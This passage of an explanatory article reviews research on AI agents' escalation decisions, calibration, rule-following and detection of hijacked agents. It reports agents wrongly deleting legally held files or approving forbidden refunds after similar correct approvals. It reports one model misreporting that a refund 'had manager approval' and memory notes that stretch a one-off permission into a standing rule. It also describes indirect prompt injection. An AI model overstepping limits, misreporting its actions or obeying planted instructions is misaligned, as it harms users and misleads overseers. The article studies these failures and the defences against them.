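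The prompts in this part of the study did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. They are defaults, and a developer who does not mention costs will get the model's default. None would suit the refund company from the first section, whose agent should escalate unless it is at least 99.9% sure. But a straight line fitted to a wide range of accuracies is a poor guide to behaviour near certainty, and some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

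Results on the driverless-car dilemmas suggest that models also respond to the type of question. The six models tested on them escalated 68% to 100% of the time, and the accuracy signal made little difference. This caution was reasonable, since their predictions were only 61% to 70% accurate with the signal. A fraudulent refund request is designed to look like an ordinary one, so models would not have the same cue to escalate.

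### How accurate the models seem to think they are

The researchers then left out the signal, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. Suppose a model escalates 30% of loan decisions without the signal, and also 30% when the signal puts accuracy at 85%. The researchers would infer that the model estimates its own accuracy at 85%.

By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The count gives a gap of one percentage point the same weight as a gap of 40, but some gaps were large, and Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its accuracy by as much as 41 points. The method also assumes that removing the signal changes only the model's estimate and not its threshold.

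An average can also hide large errors in both directions. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its own accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of Wikipedia comments. An agent with these errors would send a person many loan applications it could have handled and act on many comments it had misjudged.

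Models' confidence and caution were largely independent, so confidence alone could not predict how often a model would escalate. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, had the highest self-estimate, 97%, but also one of the two highest thresholds.

### Stating the costs in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to state the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of the models that acting on a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating. At that ratio, a model should escalate when its accuracy is below 75%. They also tried giving the models more room to reason before answering. The table shows how often each model made the better choice between acting and escalating:

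| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Signal, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither reasoning nor the cost statement helped Qwen3.5-9B much on its own, but together they raised its score by almost 17 percentage points. With reasoning alone, the model predicted more accurately but escalated less, so it acted too often. GPT-5-mini improved with the cost statement even at its lowest reasoning setting, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't let users turn its reasoning off completely.

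In the rows without a cost statement, the model had no way of knowing the ratio, so the results show how well its default happened to fit, not how well it follows instructions. The rows with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others.

Even with both changes, Qwen3.5-9B made the wrong choice about one time in five and GPT-5-mini about one time in eight, although the prompt contained both numbers they needed. A cost statement is easy to add and worth including, but the model may not apply it correctly.

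### Training a model to apply the rule

The researchers next trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples. Each one showed how to read the accuracy from the signal, subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, and multiply the error rate by the cost ratio. The result is the expected cost of acting, as a multiple of the cost of one review. If it was more than 1, the answer was to escalate.

Suppose a model is 91% accurate, so it errs 9% of the time. If a mistake is as bad as ten reviews, acting has an expected loss of 0.9 reviews, which is less than the one review that escalating requires, so the model should act. If a mistake is as bad as 20 reviews, the expected loss is 1.8 reviews and the model should escalate.

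The training examples came from the hotel, loan and Wikipedia tasks and used six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The researchers then tested the model on those three tasks and on the film task, which they had left out of training. They described the costs in three ways for each task, giving 12 combinations. The model made the right choice every time in 11 of them and 98.3% of the time in the other. The film results show that it had learned a general procedure rather than just memorising decisions about loans and hotels.

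But when the researchers removed the signal, the score fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even the 84% score overstates how well the model distinguishes between cases. Any figure between 75% and 85% means acting at cost ratios of 2 or 4 and escalating at 8 or more. A model that made up figures in that range could still score well, because at extreme ratios nearly every case has the same right answer. At a ratio of 4, where the right answer depends more on the case, the score fell to between 48% and 68%.

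The fine-tuning therefore taught the model how to use a probability, which is the easier half of the problem, but not how to find one. A company with good records could supply the probability. If 3% of past refund requests to newly added bank accounts were fraudulent, the agent could look up that figure, multiply it by 1,000 and escalate. This works only for warning signs that someone has already recorded. A new kind of fraud would look like an ordinary request and get the same low probability.

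These tasks were also quite different from a stream with rare exceptions. Half of the loan applications in the sample had been rejected, and the models were wrong in a fifth to a quarter of cases on average. The highest cost ratio in training was 50, which puts the escalation threshold at a 2% chance of error. The refund company needs a threshold of 0.1%. The trained model could probably do that multiplication too, but it would need to tell a 0.05% risk from a 0.2% risk, and the experiment didn't test whether it can.

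Reinforcement learning could in principle train the estimate and the decision together, by penalising the agent based on its results. The refund company might deduct 1 point for every escalation and 1,000 for every missed exception. But on average only one request in 1,000 is an exception, so the agent would rarely receive the larger penalty.

If the company enriched the training stream until half the requests were exceptions, it would also have to change the penalties, because an agent that learned the new base rate with the old penalties would escalate almost everything. A threshold of 0.1% in the real stream corresponds to 50% in the enriched one, by the same conversion as for a classifier trained on balanced data. The penalty for a miss in training should therefore drop from 1,000 points to 2.

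### Deciding when to stop during a task

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's models decided once for each finished prediction whether to act or escalate. An agent on a long task can ask for help at any step, and as it works it gets more evidence about whether it will succeed. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats the choice of when to ask as a problem of optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to stop gathering evidence and act.

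In Shaikh's model, a small language model works on a task and can hand it to a larger one. At each step, the small model updates its estimate of the probability that its finished answer will be right, using signals such as how evenly it spreads its probability over possible next words. Observing a signal that is twice as common in successful attempts as in failed ones doubles the estimated odds of success. Developers have to learn these ratios from past attempts with known results, because a model can produce a wrong answer without showing signs of uncertainty.

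Let c be the cost of handing over, C the cost of a wrong answer, q the probability that the larger model gets it right, k the cost of one more step and n the number of steps left. Handing over now costs c + (1 − q)C on average. Finishing the task costs nk + (1 − b)C. Handing over is cheaper when

b < q − c/C + nk/C

When no steps are left and the larger model is always right, this reduces to b < 1 − c/C, the same rule as before.

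The comparison leaves out a third option, which is to take one more step and then decide again. To include it, Shaikh works backwards from the last step. There the agent can only hand over or answer, so the option with the lower loss is easy to find for every value of b. At the step before, the agent compares the loss from handing over with the loss from taking one more step plus the expected loss of the best choice afterwards. Repeating this back to the first step gives a threshold for each step.

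Shaikh simulated tasks of 40 steps in which the small model was right 60% of the time and the larger one 90%. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for handing over and 0.002 for each step. The simple rule started with a threshold of 0.828. Since b started at 0.6, the rule handed over 62% of tasks after a single step. Under optimal stopping, the threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step and then jumped to 0.75. Waiting is worthwhile because one more step adds only a small penalty and may settle whether to hand over.

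Optimal stopping handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right, while the simple rule handed over 68% and got 93.4% right. The comparison between the rules matters more than the 96.0% figure. That figure exceeds the larger model's 90% only because Shaikh assumed that the larger model does equally well on easy and hard tasks.

In this model, a wrong answer does harm only at the end, but a coding agent can do harm partway through a task. If the twelfth step deletes a shared branch, evidence that arrives at the thirteenth is too late. The agent should treat the twelfth step like a last step and require much more confidence before taking it. Anthropic similarly advises Claude to interrupt rarely while mistakes can be undone and to pause just before a step that can't be undone.

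### Why the estimate matters more than the rule

In the simulation, a tuned constant threshold did almost as well as optimal stopping, with 95.8% right at the same cost. Errors in the estimate lowered accuracy much more than using a constant threshold did. When Shaikh altered 30% of the tasks that the small model would fail, so that their signals looked like those of successful attempts, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also asked for help in 37% of tasks instead of 47%, even though it needed more help.

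Shaikh proves a limit on how much such errors can add to the expected cost. Suppose the agent is at the last step, where the threshold is 0.75. Its true chance of being right is 70%, but it estimates 78% and answers. The expected cost is 0.30, compared with 0.25 for handing over, so the error adds 0.05. An error changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the estimate and the true value. The true value is then closer to the threshold than to the estimate, so the extra cost can't exceed C times the error, here 0.08. Under the simple rule, the average extra cost is at most C times the average error.

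This guarantee is weak when mistakes are very expensive. If a missed exception costs as much as 1,000 reviews and the average error is half a percentage point, the limit is the cost of five reviews per request. The refund company could review every request for a fifth of that. The limit is a worst case, and most errors don't move an estimate across the threshold, but the average error would have to be below a tenth of a percentage point for the limit to be lower than the cost of reviewing everything.

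Shaikh also tried the idea on real models, using a small coding model that could hand tasks to one with about five times as many parameters. The small model solved 62.3% of 257 programming tasks and the larger one solved 80.9%. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks the small model failed, so even with perfect escalation the pair would have solved only 83.3% of the 257 tasks. Real reviewers are also more likely to fail on the hardest cases.

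The agent handed a task to the larger model as soon as its estimated chance of success fell below 50%, on average 29% of the way through. It handed over 37% of tasks, and the two models together solved 74.7% of all tasks while generating slightly less text than the small model would have alone. Waiting until every answer was finished to choose which tasks to hand over gave about the same accuracy but took 41% more text than the small model alone. These figures count text from both models equally, although the larger model costs more to run.

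Stopping early also means relying on weaker evidence. The AUROC of the running estimate rose from 0.51 near the start, barely better than chance, to 0.76 at the end. The experiment used a single threshold throughout, so it supports escalating during a task but doesn't test the optimal-stopping schedule.

### Confidence on the rarest diseases

An agent's confidence may be least reliable on cases it has seldom encountered. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 real patient records, 939 of them for ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000. The models received a list of each patient's symptoms and other findings and gave five possible diagnoses, with a confidence for each.

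Seven of the eight small models ranked the right disease first in 33% to 41% of the less rare cases. On ultra-rare diseases, none of the eight exceeded 4.6%. Some diseases had many patients in the data. The drop was smaller when the researchers weighted every disease equally, but accuracy still fell by a factor of about two to six. The models' stated confidence did not fall to match, so they were badly overconfident on the ultra-rare cases.

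A model's accuracy limits what escalation can achieve. Suppose a model is right in 46 of 1,000 cases, and a hospital wants it to answer the 100 it is most sure about and refer the rest. Even if all 46 correct answers were among those 100, only 46% of the answers it gave would be right. In general, if a model is right in a share a of cases and answers a share s of them, at most a/s of its answers can be right. Recalibrating the model's confidence can't raise this limit, because it doesn't make any more of the answers correct.

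The models did worse than this limit. If Qwen2.5-14B had answered only a tenth of the ultra-rare cases, it could have been right in 42% of them. The most confident group that its confidence scores could separate contained 16% of the cases, and it was right in 18% of those. Llama-3.1-8B's scores were so uniform that its most confident group contained 92% of the cases.

The limit constrains larger models much less. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right in 18.6% of ultra-rare cases, and in 22.4% with reasoning turned on, though the second figure excludes 90 cases where it gave no usable answer. At those rates, the limit no longer prevents a model from answering a tenth of cases accurately. Accuracy on rare cases therefore depends on the model, so a developer has to check it for each one.

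An overall calibration check can miss overconfidence on rare cases. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a diagnosis with 91% confidence. If it is right for 92% of the 990 with common diseases and 5% of the ten with ultra-rare ones, it is right for about 911 patients and appears well calibrated. The hospital can't set a stricter confidence threshold for ultra-rare diseases, because it doesn't know which patients have them until someone has made the diagnosis.

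Jiang and colleagues found a better signal in programs that score every disease against the patient's findings. Exomiser, a tool clinicians already use, was right in 13.3% of ultra-rare cases. In the tenth of cases with the largest gap between the scores of its first and second candidates, it was right in 29.0%. A large gap suggests that no other candidate fits nearly as well. The top score alone was almost useless because so many cases tied.

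The gap is less useful for detecting that the right answer isn't among the candidates. When the researchers removed relevant documents from a search system's collection, the gap was worse than the top score at showing whether any relevant document remained, though it had been better at showing whether the first result was correct. An agent that chooses among known explanations for a refund request could have the same weakness. One explanation may fit far better than the others and still be wrong, if the true explanation is a fraud that nobody has listed.

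People may also misread the cases that a system doesn't flag. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Jabbour and others in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a model withheld its prediction than when they had no model at all, because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. An agent that hands over a case should therefore state that it is unsure and explain why.

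## When one correct approval leads to a wrong one

The escalation rule treats each case separately, but an agent working through a queue can see its earlier decisions. Those decisions can lead it into a mistake even if they were all right.

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that deletes old files from a shared drive. Some files carry a legal hold, an instruction to keep them as possible evidence. The agent correctly deletes one of these because the legal department has lifted its hold. Four files later, it wrongly deletes one still on hold. If the file with the lifted hold is replaced by an ordinary file, the agent stops at the held file and asks the user.

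### Two queues that differ at one position

The researchers tested 13 open-weight models that anyone can download and run on one graphics card. In their scenario, a larger model in the cloud sends requests, and a small model on the user's device decides whether to carry out each one, skip it or ask the user.

They generated queues of ten requests for three jobs: deleting files, approving refunds and removing unused software packages. The exception is at position 7, for example a refund above the agent's limit without a manager's approval. Each queue has two versions, identical except at position 3. One version has a look-alike there, such as a large refund that a manager has approved, and the other has an ordinary request. The precedent effect is the difference between the miss rates at position 7:

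precedent effect = miss rate after a look-alike − miss rate after an ordinary request

An agent that judged every request by its own record would have a precedent effect of zero. Two language models acting as reviewers agreed that request 7 was forbidden in both versions, so the look-alike did not change the right answer. The safe rate in this table is the share of queues in which the agent did not carry out the forbidden request:

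| Model | Misses after an ordinary request | Misses after a look-alike | Change in safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 84 of 1,536 | 813 of 1,536 | 94.5% to 47.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2 of 192 | 58 of 192 | 99.0% to 69.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 of 192 | 45 of 192 | 99.5% to 76.6% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 49 of 192 | 92 of 192 | 74.5% to 52.1% |
| granite-4.2-8B | 10 of 192 | 27 of 192 | 94.8% to 85.9% |
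| Gemma-4-E4B | 0 of 1,536 | 58 of 1,536 | 100% to 96.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 of 1,536 | 17 of 1,536 | 100% to 98.9% |

All 13 models missed more exceptions after a look-alike, but the least affected, Seed-OSS-36B, did so in only 4 of 1,536 queues. The table shows each model at the sampling settings that produced its largest effect. At the settings all the models shared, Seed-OSS-36B and Qwen3.8-27B made no mistakes in either version.

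Qwen3.5-9B would look almost perfect in a test without look-alikes, but in real work look-alikes may be much more common than exceptions. Suppose 5% of files have a lifted hold, and an agent has handled 20 files before it reaches one with an active hold. There is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one of those 20 was a look-alike. If the effect of a look-alike lasts until the agent reaches the active hold, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning would miss about 36% of active holds, compared with 5.5% in a test without look-alikes.

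Repeating a forbidden request makes it more likely to be approved at least once. When the researchers sent Qwen3.5-4B the same forbidden request ten times, each time in a new session, it approved the request at least once in 45% of cases with a look-alike in the queue and 7% without. The misses are concentrated on particular requests. If the model's 30% miss rate applied equally to every request, the 45% figure would be about 97%.

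The effect also appeared in an established test of customer-service agents, with the models' reasoning switched on. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning wrongly restored a suspended phone line in 237 of 384 runs after correctly restoring a similar one, compared with 18 of 384 after a different kind of change. Of seven affected models, however, only four showed the effect when approving timesheets, and none did when sending out contracts.

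### How the agent follows its earlier decision

To find the cause, Tian and colleagues took sessions in which an agent had released the look-alike and edited the record so that the agent had instead skipped it or asked the user a question. They changed nothing else, then reran the model at position 7. All seven models in the main test tended to repeat the substituted action at the exception.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that models imitate their own earlier replies and attend to them more as the conversation gets longer. But when Tian and colleagues made the same substitution at an ordinary request, the skip rate at position 7 changed only about a fifth as much, so the similarity between the look-alike and the exception must matter too.

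The researchers tested similarity by varying the amount of the earlier, correctly approved refund. The forbidden refund was always $2,400. Each miss rate here comes from 96 runs:

| Earlier approved refund | Qwen3.5-9B misses | Nemotron-3.5-Lightning misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% |
| $210 | 13% | 10% |
| $800 | 14% | 17% |
| $2,150 | 29% | 58% |
| $3,000 | 38% | 67% |
| $8,000 | 57% | 40% |

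Nemotron-3.5-Lightning misses the most exceptions when the approved refund and the next one are close in amount, as we would expect if similarity causes the misses. Qwen3.5-9B misses even more after an $8,000 approval than after a $2,150 one, although $2,150 is closer to the $2,400 refund that follows. It may be treating the largest approved refund as a new limit.

Writing each request's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. Because this gives the agent the answer, it is more useful as evidence that the agent failed to work out the status itself than as a practical fix.

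### Noticing the hold but allowing the deletion

An agent might also fail because it no longer detects the restriction. The researchers tested this in two Qwen models with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. The probe separated the exception from an ordinary request perfectly, with or without the look-alike, so the models still encoded the restriction. But it also scored the released look-alike as restricted, because it detects the legal-hold tag and not whether the hold is still active, the distinction the agent gets wrong.

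The researchers also asked some models for a one-word verdict before each action. In four models, most of the extra misses came with the verdict "ALLOWED", so the agents were misjudging the request rather than knowingly breaking the rule. In one session, Qwen3.5-9B approved refunds of $2,150 and $2,400, then reported that both "had manager approval", although only the first did. When an ordinary request replaced the look-alike, the model asked the user about the $2,400 refund and correctly noted that it lacked approval.

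Anthropic's permission classifier sometimes makes a similar mistake, treating a user's approval of one action as consent to another like it. Lowering the escalation threshold would not help much when an agent is confident that the action is allowed.

### Past decisions shown as records

A company might give an agent similar past cases to help it decide consistently. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested this with refund and claim requests that were close calls for the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They showed it the written policy and three past cases that were near-copies of the new request, and varied the facts and the recorded decisions separately. These are the shares of new requests it approved:

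| Recorded decision on the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by about 42 percentage points on average. But the model approved 55.1% of requests when it saw no past cases, and fewer when it saw three correct approvals, perhaps because those cases drew attention to what the new request lacked. It approved more than 55.1% only when the approvals it saw were wrong.

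This result differs from the precedent effect, in which correct approvals lead to more approvals. Yao and colleagues' prompts listed the rules and told the model to apply them, whereas Tian and colleagues' agents had to infer the restriction from each record. That may explain some of the difference, but restating the rule reduced the precedent effect only slightly. The requests also differed, since Yao and colleagues chose ones that were borderline for the model.

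Similarity mattered here too. Changing the recorded decisions in past cases moved approval by 43 points when those cases were near-copies of the request itself, but by only 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy.

Larger models can make a related mistake across sessions. In Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), *The Memory Trap*, a user told an agent during a minor coding chore that it didn't need to keep asking for confirmation. The agent then wrote a note for later sessions. Across five Claude models, 69% to 94% of these notes stated a standing rule. With such notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without a necessary check in 35% to 81% of simulated high-stakes tasks, compared with less than 1% without the notes. Unlike in the precedent effect, the user had relaxed a rule, but only for one small job.

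### Training with matched look-alikes

Tian and colleagues' remedy is Paired Decision Distillation. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. Here the students are the affected agents, and the teacher is Qwen3.8-27B, which rarely makes the mistake.

The researchers first generated 384 training queues, each containing an exception and a released look-alike. The exception comes first in some queues and second in others. Each queue has a matching version in which someone has lifted the restriction on the exception, so carrying out that request is correct. A student therefore sees nearly the same record refused in one conversation and released in another, and has to learn what distinguishes them.

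The teacher then works through every queue once. If it releases the exception in more than 19 of the 384 original queues (about 5%), training stops, because the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with its correct decisions. The researchers discard conversations with badly formatted replies but do not correct the teacher's decisions.

Next, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's replies at four turns in each conversation: the look-alike, the exception, one ordinary request and one step where the teacher moves on to the next item. For each conversation, the training loss is

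loss = −Σ log P(teacher's reply | conversation so far)

with the sum taken over the four turns. The loss falls as the student gives the teacher's replies a higher probability. Training changes only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and leaves the original model as it was.

Finally, the student has to pass two tests against needless refusal. It must complete ordinary requests about as often as before and not ask the user about them noticeably more often. A student that refused everything would have a perfect safe rate but fail the first test.

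All 11 students passed. On new queues from the same three jobs, their safe rates after a look-alike were between 99.9% and 100%, and they released the look-alike at least as often as before. The untrained granite-4.2-8B had released only two-thirds of look-alikes, so training reduced both its false alarms and its misses, which moving its threshold could not have done.

### What happens without the look-alikes

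The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time. The table gives safe rates after a look-alike:

| Student | Untrained | Full method | No released look-alikes in training | Affected teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.3% | 100% | 93.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.3% | 100% | 97.7% | 36.5% |
| granite-4.2-8B | 81.8% | 100% | 42.1% | 38.5% |

When trained on correct refusals without released look-alikes, both Qwen models still improved, but granite-4.2-8B became much less safe than before. This supports training on matched pairs and shows that developers should retest each model after safety training, even if the same data helped another model.

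The last column shows student models trained on the actions of Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the most affected model. These students also missed exceptions in queues with no look-alike. As with the blood-cell labels, training passed on the mistakes of the source that supplied the answers.

Applying the loss to every turn instead of four gave no extra protection and took more than four times as long.

The method worked less consistently on two kinds of work that the students had not trained on, approving timesheets and sending out maintenance orders. It removed at least 96% of the precedent effect in most students, including Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, but only about 9% in Nemotron-Cascade-2, and that reduction could be chance. The result for Jais-3-7B was also poor, but its precedent effect on these tasks was only 0.4 percentage points, too small to measure a reduction reliably. A developer cannot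 assume that the training will carry over to a new task.

Even the new tasks came from the same generator as the training queues, and the main tests ran with the models' reasoning turned off. The effect of a look-alike is smaller with reasoning on, but still serious. A look-alike raised the chance that Nemotron-3.5-Lightning would give in at least once in ten requests from 15% to 42% with reasoning, and from 18% to 75% without it.

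### Clean-context review and other fixes

Tian and colleagues compared their method with five fixes that leave the model's weights unchanged. One is clean-context review. Before the agent releases anything, the same model sees that request alone in a new session and must agree that it is allowed. Another fix gives the agent a tool that looks up each item's true status. For some of the models, these are the shares of the precedent effect that each fix removed:

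| Model | Paired Decision Distillation | Status lookup | Clean-context review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 100% | 97% | 82% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 100% | 54% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| granite-4.2-8B | 100% | 119% | 0% |

A figure above 100% means that, with the fix, the agent missed fewer exceptions after a look-alike than after an ordinary request.

Clean-context review needs an extra model call for every release, and it made agents ask the user more often about ordinary requests. The status tool helps only if the company has reliable status records. If it does, ordinary software could block forbidden actions without a model call, which would be safer for something like a legal hold.

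The other three fixes also had drawbacks. The first reruns each decision with a few earlier items deleted and blocks the release if the answer changes. It worked in all four models tested, but one of them then asked too many questions and another completed fewer ordinary requests. The second rewrites the record so that someone else appears to have released the look-alike. It helped in six of seven models but did not help with timesheets. The third, an instruction to check each item's status, worked in one experiment and failed in another.

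Evidence from other tasks gives modest support for reviewing in a new session. Song (*Cross-Context Review*, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts that a model had written, then had the model review them. A review in a new session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines precision and recall, while a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, close enough to 28.6% that the difference could be chance.

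A developer could also clear the agent's history periodically. In Wan and colleagues' tests on eight tasks, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 54.4 with the full history to 68.9. However, the tasks, such as finding a way through a maze, didn't test whether the agent obeyed rules, and clearing the history can also delete the rules.

### Prohibitions that fade or disappear

Many agents shorten a long conversation by replacing its older part with a summary. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether models still follow rules given earlier in the conversation after this happens, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company or a spending limit of $100. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was in full view, but after one round of summarising, they broke it in 30% of trials. The models always obeyed the rule when the summary kept it, and broke it in 38% of trials when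 the summary left it out.

The model that writes the summary matters more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of trials when it used its own summaries and 53% when it used DeepSeek's. Violations of company rules rose most, from 0% to 50%, while violations of general safety norms, which models tend to follow anyway, rose by 6 percentage points. Chen used very short summaries, so violation rates may be lower in systems that allow longer ones. Putting the rule back after every summary, which takes about 47 tokens, reduced violations to zero.

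Models can also stop following rules that are still in the conversation. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models five prohibitions and three requirements about formatting near the start of a debugging session and later asked for a report. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time.

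The general claim that prohibitions fade and requirements last is weaker than that example suggests. Mistral mostly obeyed three of the other four prohibitions, and Gemma 4 31B obeyed almost every rule throughout. Qwen 3.5 often left out a required tag at the end of its replies. A ban on bullet points may also fade faster than a ban on deleting files, because reports often use bullet points and models have no safety training against them.

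Self-copying may explain part of the difference. An agent that includes the incident number in every reply can copy its earlier replies, but avoiding bullet points gives it no example to copy. Once it uses bullet points, those become an example too. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at regular intervals. For an agent doing routine work, "never pay a new account without asking" would be a sensible rule to repeat.

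### Little resemblance to human vigilance decline

The evidence mostly points to causes other than the vigilance decline seen in people who watch for rare events. People miss more of these events the longer they watch, but the precedent effect appears after an agent releases a single look-alike and is only slightly stronger after four.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models judge code, comments or meals after a series of answers that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The next verdict shifted towards the earlier answers by about five percentage points on average, and 50 answers had no more effect than five. Verdicts on obviously bad items, such as code with serious security flaws, barely changed. Temkit recommends judging each item in a new conversation, which would also remove any precedent.

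The fading of prohibitions is closer to vigilance decline because it gets worse during a session. But in Gamage's data, the amount of text predicted failures, while the number of turns did not. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) uses "fatigue" to describe how models deteriorate over long texts, including how they stop following instructions. This pattern resembles human fatigue, but it isn't evidence that models tire as people do. Restoring one missing sentence was enough to make Chen's agents obey the rule again, whereas a tired screener needs a rest.

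*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) took a hypothesis from vigilance research without claiming that the cause was the same. Three small models repeatedly used a tool that failed between once in five calls and once in 10,000. Mao expected their explanations of a failure to get longer as failures became rarer, then collapse once failures were rare enough to be mistaken for noise. When the prompt required the models to explain every failure immediately, the explanations lengthened to a peak of 28 words when 5% of calls failed, then fell to and stayed at 17 to 19 words at the three lowest failure rates. The expected collapse did not occur, but this prompt gave the models no chance to overlook a failure.

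## Detecting hijacked agents when attacks are rare

Some exceptions are deliberate. An attacker may plant text in an email or web page to redirect an agent that reads it. If the agent obeys, it works for the attacker instead of the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A company can look for hijacked agents by running a detector over the record of each finished session. The record lists the tools the agent used, such as a mail client or a payment service, and what they returned. An analyst then examines the sessions the detector flags.

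### Learning what normal activity looks like

A developer with many examples of hijacked sessions can train a classifier to tell them from ordinary ones. Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks, because the detector learns what ordinary sessions look like and flags any that differ. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) mentions one such detector, Trajectory Guard, an autoencoder trained only on harmless sessions. It compresses each session into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. It learns to rebuild ordinary sessions well, so a large error suggests that a session is unusual.

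Flagging unusual sessions can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but unusual sessions are often harmless. An agent that processes expenses all year will look abnormal in the week it helps with the annual audit. A hijacked agent can also look normal, for example if it sends one ordinary email to the wrong person.

Some detectors compare each session with templates of normal work. *TraceAegis*, one of these, performs well in its own tests but needs labelled templates for every scenario, according to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026).

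### Two intrusions in a million records

The rarity of attacks was already a problem for software that detects break-ins to computer networks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions, for a base rate of 0.002%.

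As with the refund detector, the false-alarm rate affects the share of alarms that are real far more than the catch rate does. Suppose a detector catches the day's two intrusions but also flags one in 1,000 harmless events. It will raise about 100 false alarms a day, and 2% of its alarms will be real. If it instead flags one harmless event in 100,000, it will raise about one false alarm a day, and two-thirds of its alarms will be real. Even if it then catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms will be real.

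Axelsson concluded that a useful detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000. The published anomaly detectors in the comparison raised false alarms at least ten times as often. The best detectors of known attacks came close to the target, but they caught a much smaller share of new attacks.

The target depends on Axelsson's guess that most security staff would lose faith in the alarms if half were false. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, and inferred this from research in power stations and factories. Later alarm experiments by Manzey and colleagues gave the guess some support.

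A monitor can now raise very few alerts across millions of agent sessions. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions by its own coding agents over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many during deliberate tests. The monitor targets agents that misbehave on their own, not hijacked ones. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but that is weak evidence that it catches cases nobody noticed.

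### How often agents meet planted instructions

The share of agent sessions that attackers hijack is unknown, but planted instructions are rare on the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages for phrases typical of such instructions and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 of them, about one page in 124,000. Fewer than half of the matching passages were genuine, and others came from harmless sources such as tutorials and news articles about the problem.

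In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google describes the same difficulty in its own search. It also found that malicious instructions became 32% more common between November 2025 and February 2026.

A company can't reliably estimate its own base rate from these counts. A search for known phrases misses new ones, and an agent that answers email from strangers may encounter more attacks than one that reads web pages. Many agents also ignore the planted instructions they encounter.

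### A high AUROC with mostly false alerts

Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 evaluations of detectors for hijacked or malfunctioning agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

To measure the effect of rarity, they trained several detectors on AgentDrift, Pinjari and Saint-Germain's collection of 12,536 artificial sessions. The detectors learned from labelled attacks, so they are not anomaly detectors in the strict sense. The simplest used ten measures of behaviour, such as session length and the number of different tools used. Another added a count of how often the agent used each tool. A third, a small neural network, also read the tool calls in order, and a fourth used the full text of every step.

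The researchers set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. They then tested the detectors on 831 hijacked sessions and 825 harmless ones, and calculated the precision for a stream in which 2% of sessions are hijacked:

| Information used | AUROC | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
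| Behaviour and order of calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |

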